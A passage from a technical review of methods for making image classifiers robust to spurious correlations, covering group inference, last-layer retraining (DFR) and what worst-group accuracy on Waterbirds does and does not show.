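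*Correct-n-Contrast* (2022) keeps the first network but adds a contrastive loss to the second one's training, which makes its features more similar for some pairs of images and less similar for others. If the first network misclassified a waterbird in a forest, the features of that image should end up close to those of waterbirds it classified correctly and far from those of landbirds in forests.

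Clustering methods infer groups from the first network's features or outputs rather than from its mistakes. GEORGE clusters the features and then trains a robust model using the clusters as groups. SPARE clusters the outputs within each class after a few passes through the data, while the outputs still depend mostly on the spurious feature, and then samples images from the small clusters more often.

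*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL, 2021) divides the training images into groups using the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM penalizes a network whose confidence is wrong in any of a given set of environments. EIIL starts with a trained network and searches for the division of the images that makes this penalty as large as possible. A network that relies on the background is underconfident where the background fits the label and overconfident where it does not, so the division with the largest penalty separates the majority from the minority. Group DRO then trains on the two parts as groups.

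Han and Zou's own method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute. It looks for an attribute that correlates with the class more strongly in the training data than in a comparison set with different group proportions, such as the validation images. On Waterbirds, the background matches the class less often in the balanced validation set than in the training data, while the bird's appearance is equally informative in both. The comparison images do not need labels.

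Han and Zou tested three ways of inferring the groups with the same four second steps. One of these was Mixup, which blends pairs of images. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of an ordinary network | 75.6% | 79.4% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| EIIL | 77.2% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
| GIC | 80.2% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 86.3% |

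Replacing the mistakes with GIC's groups raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.6 points. Changing the second step while keeping the same inferred groups made a larger difference, up to 8.5 points. With the true groups, group DRO reached 89.9% and Mixup 89.2% in the same comparison, so errors in the inferred groups seem to lower group DRO's accuracy by almost ten points and Mixup's by about three. Some of these errors are understandable, as GIC tends to classify water scenes with prominent trees as land. Mixup may tolerate such errors better because it does not depend on the size of each group.

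### When the mistakes are the wrong images

The recipe depends on the first network's mistakes being minority images. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived how many of them should be. Let ρ be the share of training images with the usual pairing, and suppose the network's answer follows the background except in a small fraction ε of images, in every group alike. Then

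$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%, but the share in the error set of Just Train Twice was only about 46%. The formula assumes that the network misclassifies nearly all minority images, whereas the network in Just Train Twice misclassified only about half of them. It also misclassified 13% of the waterbirds on water, where the background should have helped.

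Methods that train a second network with extra weight on the first network's mistakes can also give extra weight to mislabeled images. If a random 1% of the training labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 35 landbirds on land backgrounds would be labeled "waterbird". A first network that relies on the background would misclassify them along with the 56 real waterbirds on land backgrounds, and the second network would train with extra weight on both. The dataset's known labeling errors affect far fewer landbirds on land backgrounds, so Waterbirds is a mild test of this weakness.

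Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns the spurious feature more slowly. They built a dataset called SpuCoSun, which reverses the roles in Waterbirds. The class is the type of place, and the spurious feature is an object that an image generator added to the scene. In the fast version, the usual object for recreational places was always a golf ball. In the slow version, it was a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, a mix that takes longer to learn as one category. The images were otherwise the same, and 98.5% of each class had its usual kind of object.

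| Method | Group labels in training | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |

In the slow version, ordinary training did better and Just Train Twice did worse, going from 0.9 to 14.1 points behind group balancing, which draws equally from the true groups. Joshi and colleagues explain that the early network already relies partly on the core feature, so it classifies more of the minority images correctly and the method misses them. They confirmed that the inference methods assigned more minority images to the majority groups in this version. The result is clearest for Just Train Twice. SPARE lost 4.1 points, which is harder to distinguish from chance with about 250 test images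 per group, and EIIL did not get worse. Joshi and colleagues describe EIIL as far behind the methods that know the groups, but it scored slightly above one of them, group DRO.

Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of groups, and found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger when there were more groups. Averaged over all methods, the gap was at most 5 percentage points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. It grew both for methods that infer the groups and for methods that receive the true group labels. They think this happens mainly because it is hard to find settings that suit many small groups at once.

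Chance probably explains part of the trend, because it lowers the worst measured accuracy more when there are more groups. With sixteen groups of 250 test images and a true accuracy of 70% in each, the lowest score would average about 65%. The datasets also differ in their classes and images, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can vary the number of groups while holding everything else fixed.

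### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to do without group labels in the validation set as well. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the features of an ordinarily trained network and calculate the average position of each class. They treat an image as a minority example if it lies closer to the other class's average than to its own. In a simplified model, the core feature has the values ±1 and the spurious feature has the values ±*B*. They prove that this rule finds exactly the minority examples if

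$$(2\rho - 1)^2 B^4 > 1$$

When ρ is 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature, but when ρ is 0.6, it needs to be 2.2 times as strong. The method can therefore miss a weak shortcut, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Next, they average the two parts of each class with equal weight to estimate where the center of the class would be if the backgrounds were balanced. They learn a rescaling of the features that moves all images of a class toward that center, then fit a new classifier with equal numbers of presumed majority and minority images. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Rescaling without balanced sampling gave 87.9%, and balanced sampling without rescaling gave 86.9%, so either step alone produces most of the gain. Li and colleagues compared the method with Just Train Twice (86.7%),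 Correct-n-Contrast (88.5%), group DRO (91.4%) and several others.

The method uses no group labels, but it learns the rescaling from the balanced validation images. It is unclear how well it would work with a validation set as skewed as the training set.

Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the network. After a first round of training, they divide each class into an "easy" part, which the network classified correctly, and a "hard" part, which it misclassified. They then give the network a separate output for each part and continue training, and they can divide the parts again in a third round. For a new image, the strongest output gives both the class and the part. A user can therefore see whether the network has treated an image as typical or unusual, whereas Just Train Twice discards its error set after training.

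On Waterbirds, the hard landbird part contained 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird part contained 74% of the waterbirds on land. The parts still mix backgrounds. The easy landbird part contained 92.3% of the landbirds on land, so if these rates apply to the training set, the hard part could contain up to 269 landbirds on land and about 151 on water. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. Garg and colleagues compared this with Waterbirds scores for eight other methods, all copied from earlier papers. Among the methods without group labels, GEORGE scored 76.2% and ExMap, from Chakraborty and colleagues, scored 92.5%. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of each image influenced the network's answer.

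Other methods change the pictures. MaskTune, introduced by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues in 2022, covers the regions that most influenced the first network's answer and continues training on what is left. Li and colleagues list it at 86.4%. A program could also cut out the birds and swap their backgrounds, which would break the correlation directly. It would need hand-drawn masks for at least some images to learn where the birds are, and whoever chose this method would already have to suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

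### Group labels that remain in the tuning

Papers disagree about which methods need group labels. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice as using none in the validation set, while Garg and colleagues list it as using them. Garg and colleagues are correct, because the original researchers chose all the method's settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. The table below separates the possible uses of the labels. The EIIL and SPARE scores come from Joshi and colleagues.

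| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes | 86.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | None | Yes | 88.5% |
| EIIL | None | Yes | 83.5% |
| SPARE | None | Yes | 91.6% |
| GIC with Mixup | None | Yes | 86.3% |
| GEORGE | None | No | 76.2% |
| ExMap | None | No | 92.5% |
| Li and colleagues | None | No | 91.1% |
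| Garg and colleagues | None | No | 88.0% |

The methods in the upper half depend heavily on tuning. In *Just Train Twice*, choosing settings by average validation accuracy lowered the method's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%, and that of *Learning from Failure* from 78.0% to 44.1%. Idrissi and colleagues later measured a similar loss for Just Train Twice. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. Searching also takes about 100 times as much computation for methods that infer groups, because every combination of settings requires inferring the groups and training again. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring how accurately a method infers the groups of labeled validation images, and training the second network only for the most promising settings.

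The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. The smaller sample would have had about seven waterbirds on land, so one image would change that group's accuracy by 14 points. The larger sample would have had about 13, and a sample with the training set's proportions would need about 1,100 images to include that many.

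### Two validation images per group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under these harder conditions. They did not use Waterbirds or test Just Train Twice. Their five image datasets included faces, tissue samples and synthetic squares. They made two versions of four of these datasets, and each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in every minority group.

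With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model is truly 80% accurate on a minority group and another is 60% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, the better model scores higher on the two images only 46% of the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average of the four group accuracies, in which one minority image counts for 12.5 points. On one version of the tissue data, the uncorrected network had an average group accuracy of 75.0% in validation and 55.3% on the test set.

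The methods that used true group labels gave uneven results. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% on one version of the squares, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on one version of the faces. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the labels by clustering heatmaps, but this failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On one of the others, group DRO did better with the inferred labels than with the true ones, which they attribute to the unreliable choice of settings.

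The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then decides whether the object's class has changed. If only a watermark or the background brightness has changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. Across the nine datasets, average group accuracy was 64.7% before correction, 71.3% with group DRO and 84.1% with this method.

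The comparison with group DRO favored the teacher-based method in some respects. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of training with it from the start. The teacher was a network trained on data with balanced groups, which someone with only the skewed data would not have. A human expert could replace the teacher without knowing what the shortcut is, but would have to judge four altered versions of each image. For 1,000 images, that would take about 4,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 for labeling the groups directly.

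## Retraining only the last layer

Someone who has labeled the groups in a few hundred images can use those images to fit part of a network as well as to tune its training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed refitting only the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a network can recognize birds but relies too much on the background, new weights in this layer could be enough to correct the problem.

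### Deep feature reweighting

The method is called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). On Waterbirds it has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the 4,795 training images in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest of the network, and compute the 2,048 features of every validation image.
3. Draw the same number of validation images from each group. The smallest groups have 133 images, so this balanced subset has 532.
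4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

If φ(*x*) stands for the frozen features and the class *y* is +1 or −1, each regression looks for

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{i} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot \phi(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

The last term sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps because there are almost four times as many features as images. Without the term, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The term's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation set, chose λ on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

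Every subset contains all the validation waterbirds, because both waterbird groups have exactly 133 images. The subsets differ only in their landbirds, and ten draws together use about 96% of those. Since the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores for each image.

On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These scores are close to group DRO's, except on MultiNLI, where DFR was three points lower. The method also works on a badly trained network. Across eight training setups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after.

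The comparison with group DRO gives DFR an advantage because DFR trains on validation images that most other methods use only for tuning. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set instead, DFR scored 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with the same labels.

They attribute this loss to reusing images that the network has already fitted, whose features differ from those of new images in the same group. To check this, they left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to refit the last layer. The score on CelebA rose to 89.0%, but on Waterbirds it stayed about the same, at 89.9%. They recommend collecting a balanced validation set and using it for both tuning and retraining.

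### Birds on a gray background

Retraining the last layer can only work if the earlier layers already extract useful information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with a foreground-only test, replacing every background with uniform gray. They trained four networks in the ordinary way, starting from ImageNet weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Test with original backgrounds | Test on gray |
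|---|---|---|
| Usual background for 50% of birds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Usual background for 95% of birds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Usual background for all birds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three networks scored within a point of each other on gray backgrounds, and chance could explain the difference. Even the network trained with no minority examples could classify birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

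The network in the last row trained only on gray backgrounds, so it could not have learned that waterbirds go with water. It still misclassified a quarter of the worst group when the birds appeared in front of real scenery. Unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy, the usual score, even when the training data has no correlation between bird and background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When bird and background had a 95% correlation in training, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the original pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds with no bird. When training included no minority examples, it was 36.1% on the original pictures and 92.7% on the backgrounds alone. The networks relied on the bird even though they could classify the background without it, which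 is hard to explain if networks use backgrounds simply because they are easier to learn than birds.

The results on gray make sense if the network adds up separate evidence from the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a network's *logits*, the scores from which it calculates class probabilities, for the full picture, the bird on gray and the background alone. The logit for the full picture was approximately the sum of the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as a landbird. On gray, the forest's contribution disappears and the network classifies the bird correctly. It also does so if retraining shrinks the forest's contribution from −3 to −1, because the total is then 1.

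An ideal classifier would add evidence in the same way, since taking logarithms turns the product in Yang and colleagues' formula into a sum. So although additivity explains how changing the weights can correct the network, it doesn't show that the background originally had too much influence.

### Where the core feature can be recovered

Waterbirds is a lenient test of what ordinary training learns, since the networks start from ImageNet weights. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem on the Dominoes datasets by training small networks from random weights. Each image has two halves, like the stacked images that Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The top half is a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half, which determines the label, is a handwritten seven or nine in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The digit on top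 matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

When the match was perfect, the networks used only the top digit and scored 0% on their worst group in all three datasets. The researchers then refitted the last layer on balanced images to test whether the features contained information about the bottom half. As a control, they trained other networks on the top digits alone and refitted their last layers on the full images. Any success here must come from general-purpose features, because the networks had never trained on the bottom half.

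| Bottom half | Refitted network after a 100% match | Control trained on top digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | Similar to the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | Similar to the control | 61.4% |

Only the first dataset gives clear evidence that a network learned the harder half when the easier half was enough. On clothes the refitted network did well, but so did the control. On cars and trucks the refitted network scored not far above chance. When the two halves matched in 99% or 95% of training images, refitted networks were almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone, in all three datasets. A few exceptions in the training data were therefore enough for the networks to learn about cars and trucks, even though the digit was much easier to learn.

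A similar experiment used digits in five classes, each with its own usual color. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4% when color and class were 99.5% correlated, and from 0% to 77.3% when they were perfectly correlated. Both results are well below the 94.5% of a network trained on data without the correlation, so some information about shape was missing or hard to extract.

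### Better weights or better features

Group DRO changes the whole network, so one might expect it to produce better features than ordinary training. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in several ways. If the networks trained with group DRO had learned more about the birds, they should still have done better after DFR retrained every network's last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

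| First-stage training | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69% | 91% | 44% | 89% |
| Group reweighting | 68% | 91% | 49% | 85% |
| Group reweighting, early stopping | 77% | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| Group DRO | 68% | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Most of group DRO's advantage disappeared after retraining. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their weights were already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern on two text datasets, satellite images and chest X-rays. No specialized training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining.

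Early stopping and strong penalties on large weights also seem to affect mainly the last layer. Without early stopping, group DRO scored only 68% on Waterbirds, but retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. On CelebA, removing the penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. This helps explain why group DRO needed so much regularization in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, even though its features were little better than those from ordinary training.

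The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy before it. Their best model was ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then on standard ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with ordinary training and 97.2% after DFR.

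Because of the labeling errors, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93%. The retrained model scored 97.2%, so it has probably learned some of those errors, which also occur in its validation images. Above about 93%, a higher score may partly measure how well a method reproduces wrong labels.

### How much comes from ImageNet

The strongest evidence for DFR comes from networks that could recognize many birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the starting weights and by skipping training on Waterbirds. All scores are worst-group accuracies.

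| Starting weights | Ordinary training on the dataset | Waterbirds, before DFR | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, before DFR | CelebA, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | No | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |
| Random | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

The objection is largely right about Waterbirds. A network that had never trained on Waterbirds lost only about four points, while one trained only on Waterbirds lost 39. The dataset has just 4,795 training images, too few for ordinary training to teach a network much about birds from scratch. On CelebA, which has far more images, a network without pretraining came within about three points of the best result. Together with the results on the digits and the easier Dominoes datasets, this supports the claim that ordinary training can learn core features by itself if it has enough data.

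With stronger pretraining, training the network on Waterbirds makes almost no difference. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored 94.0% with only a new last layer and 94.3% when the network had first trained on Waterbirds. ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features. Their finding that group DRO's features are no better is also weak evidence on this dataset, because pretraining hadn't left either method much to learn about birds.

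### What survives retraining

DFR reduces the influence of the background without removing it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and reported every group:

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
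| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Retraining reduced the gap between the two backgrounds from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds and from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds. With 642 waterbird images per group, the remaining gap for waterbirds could be due to chance. The remaining gap for landbirds is unlikely to be, given 2,255 images per group, so the background probably still affects some answers.

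Le and colleagues looked for the cause in photographs of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group, and used heatmaps to see which part of the image activated individual features. Some features responded to the patch and others to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

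Mixed features of this kind limit the method, because DFR can give each feature only one weight and so must keep or discard both parts together. But there is little evidence that these features cause mistakes. Le and colleagues show a few examples, acknowledge that heatmaps may be inaccurate, and do not extend the finding to other datasets. They also take the large share of weights that DFR set to zero, 65% on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images, as a sign that it discards irrelevant features. The regression's penalty is designed to produce zeros, however, and it can also discard a useful feature that overlaps with another.

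The accuracies on the skin images are also hard to interpret. Before retraining, the network was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch (65.0% and 64.4%), so the shortage of malignant training images probably caused more of its mistakes than the patches did. Among lesions without a patch, DFR raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant ones but lowered it from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign ones. Le and colleagues report 85.8% as the worst-group accuracy because they keep the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, the lowest accuracy of any group, it rose only to 77.7%.

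### Information in earlier layers

A network may also discard information about the object before the last layer. The failure on cars and trucks is consistent with this, although that network may never have extracted the information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore gave the new classifier features from every layer. They fitted a linear classifier to all the features on balanced data, with a penalty that removes weak ones, and kept the features with the largest weights. They then trained a fresh classifier on those features.

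| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

These worst-group accuracies only modestly support the idea. The gain on CelebA is equivalent to about five of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the new score is almost the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with ordinary DFR. On the medical images, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between DFR runs. On Waterbirds, the extra layers lowered the score by the equivalent of about 12 birds. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the network seems to lose little useful information before its last layer.

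Retraining the earlier layers on the small balanced set works less well. Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialized and retrained different parts of the network on Waterbirds. The network scored 93.1% when they retrained the last layer or the last two layers, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they retrained the whole network. Fine-tuning the whole network from ImageNet weights on the same balanced images gave 89.3%.

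### Where the improvement comes from

Some variants of ordinary training lower worst-group accuracy in ways that retraining can repair. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned whole networks on class-balanced data. When they balanced the classes by sampling the smaller one more often or giving it more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training went on, probably because the network memorized the few minority examples in the smaller class.

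Discarding images from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where making the two classes the same size keeps only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds by discarding landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds by two to one, then drawing both classes equally often. This gave 81.1% with a ConvNeXt network, compared with 79.9% when they drew both classes equally often from the full set. They also found that larger pretrained models usually had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable class-balancing method.

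They found that, within a class, the features of minority images were almost always more spread out than those of majority images, even after class balancing. Minority images may therefore be harder for a linear classifier to separate, whatever its weights, so correcting only the last layer may not be enough.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, then asked why retraining had sometimes seemed to help even when the retraining images were as unbalanced as the training set. Their measurements did not support the explanation they first suspected, that long training squeezes the features of each class toward a single point dominated by the majority group. Under this hypothesis, the features of new images would not be squeezed, so a classifier fitted to them might find a better boundary. But the training features had not collapsed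 even after more than three times the usual training, and the retrained classifier was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

The balance of the groups explained the results better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage and for retraining. Retraining gave a clear gain only when its data were better balanced than the first stage's, and it lowered the score when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results of retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with those of ordinary training on data with the same ratio.

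Methods that seem to do without balanced groups often balance them indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, a variant from 2023, refits the last layer on held-out training images with the weights

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out images in that class, and γ is a setting. If γ is 4, an image with a probability of 0.10 counts about 35 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 0.99. The first network is usually less sure about minority images, so these images count more in retraining. Another method balanced only the classes, but on Waterbirds it retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, where the groups are already much better balanced than in the training set.

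This limits DFR's usefulness to someone who has only skewed data. Holding out a fifth of the Waterbirds training set would provide only about 11 waterbirds on land. If a small balanced set does exist, retraining the last layer on it takes little compute. Hill and colleagues found that retraining could also undo the damage from a poor method of class balancing on CelebA, which suggests that much of the collapse seen in 2024 happened in the last layer.

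### Editing the features

Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, keep the network frozen but change the features on which the last layer trains. On Waterbirds, the method starts with the features of 16 training images from each class and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the 64 validation images in each class with the highest loss.
2. Train the last layer for 15 steps on the features of the 32 training images, and measure the resulting loss on the difficult validation images.
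3. Adjust the 32 sets of features to reduce that loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Update the last layer on the adjusted features.

The method uses the difficult images to guide its changes to the features, but it never trains the last layer directly on those images. When the researchers fed the adjusted features into an image generator, some landbirds on land turned into landbirds on water. The method had thus created substitutes for the missing minority images without background labels.

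Worst-group accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 92.3% for DFR in the same table. The difference is about five birds, and both scores are close to the level where labeling errors matter. The more useful result is that the method performed about as well as DFR while using group labels only to choose its settings. It still benefits from the balanced validation set. A validation set of the same size with the training set's proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so most of the 64 difficult waterbirds would have to come from the majority group.

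Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tested the method on bird photographs without first training the network on them. With frozen ImageNet features, it identified the correct species, out of 200, in 72.9% of CUB photographs, close to the 75.0% of a fully fine-tuned network. This is further evidence that a network can learn most of what it needs for the simpler Waterbirds task from ImageNet. Results were weaker with frozen features from CLIP, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 68.4% to 80.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier layers may also need training if the frozen features don't contain enough information about the object.

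## What a low worst-group accuracy does and does not show

Kirichenko and colleagues raised a network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points without changing any of its features. The score therefore depends on how a network combines its features as well as on which features it has learned. A low score on Waterbirds often means that the network relies on the background, which is still the usual interpretation of low scores in papers. But class imbalance, too few images, difficult or mislabeled pictures and poor tuning can also lower the score.

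### The case for the usual reading

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, gives the standard argument that a model will have high worst-group accuracy if it does not exploit spurious attributes. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) goes further and uses the gap between average and worst-group accuracy to measure reliance on those attributes. Both assume that the model can recognize the birds. A classifier that is bad at recognizing waterbirds will have low worst-group accuracy whether or not it uses the background.

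The average accuracy helps to rule out the possibility that the network is equally bad at one class of bird on either background. Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group for ordinary training. Suppose the worst group was waterbirds on land. If the background made no difference, accuracy on waterbirds on water would also be about 60%, and the weighted average could not exceed 90.7% even with every landbird correct. An average of 97.3% requires at least 89.9% accuracy on waterbirds on water. The two groups contain different birds, but chance differences between them are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. If the worst group was landbirds on water, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 38 points between the two landbird groups.

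The gap also limits how many answers would change if someone moved the birds. Let *a* and *b* be the accuracies for the same birds on land and on water. With only two classes, two different answers for one bird mean that one of them is wrong, so

$$|a-b| \;\le\; P(\text{the answer changes}) \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b)$$

Switching between land and water backgrounds would change this network's answers for roughly 30% to 50% of the waterbirds. A high worst-group accuracy is enough by itself to put an upper limit on this share. If every group scores at least 95%, switching the background can change at most 10% of the answers. A low worst-group accuracy doesn't set a lower limit on the share unless the accuracy on the other background is also known.

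A gap in accuracy within a class shows that the background affects the answers, but it does not show that the network learned the pairing of birds and backgrounds. Even the network trained only on gray backgrounds misclassified a quarter of its worst group when tested on real scenery.

### The same score with and without the background

A hypothetical classifier shows how worst-group accuracy can fail to reflect how much a classifier relies on the background. It adds a bird score and a background term for each picture, and labels the picture "waterbird" if the sum is above a threshold. The bird score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds. The background term is +1 on water and −1 on land. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the Waterbirds training set.

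| Background term | Threshold | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Included | 0 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Removed | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Removed | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.2% |

With the background term included, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 84%. The classifier relies on the background as much as before, because moving a bird from water to land still lowers the classifier's number for it by 2. Removing the background term as well raises worst-group accuracy to 98%. But a classifier that ignores the background and has its threshold at 1 also scores 84%, because it misses some waterbirds on both backgrounds. Its average accuracy is 12 points higher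 than its worst-group accuracy, and it would be wrong to take that gap as a sign of reliance on the background.

Comparing accuracy within one class avoids this mistake. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, define a score for a class *c* and an attribute *a*:

$$\gamma(a,c) = \tanh\left|\log \frac{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

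For waterbirds and water, the measure is 0 at either threshold when the invented classifier has no background term. When the classifier has the term, the measure is 0.59 at a threshold of 1 and 0.17 at a threshold of 0. The measure correctly distinguishes some reliance from none here, but its size still depends on the threshold.

### How much a new threshold recovers

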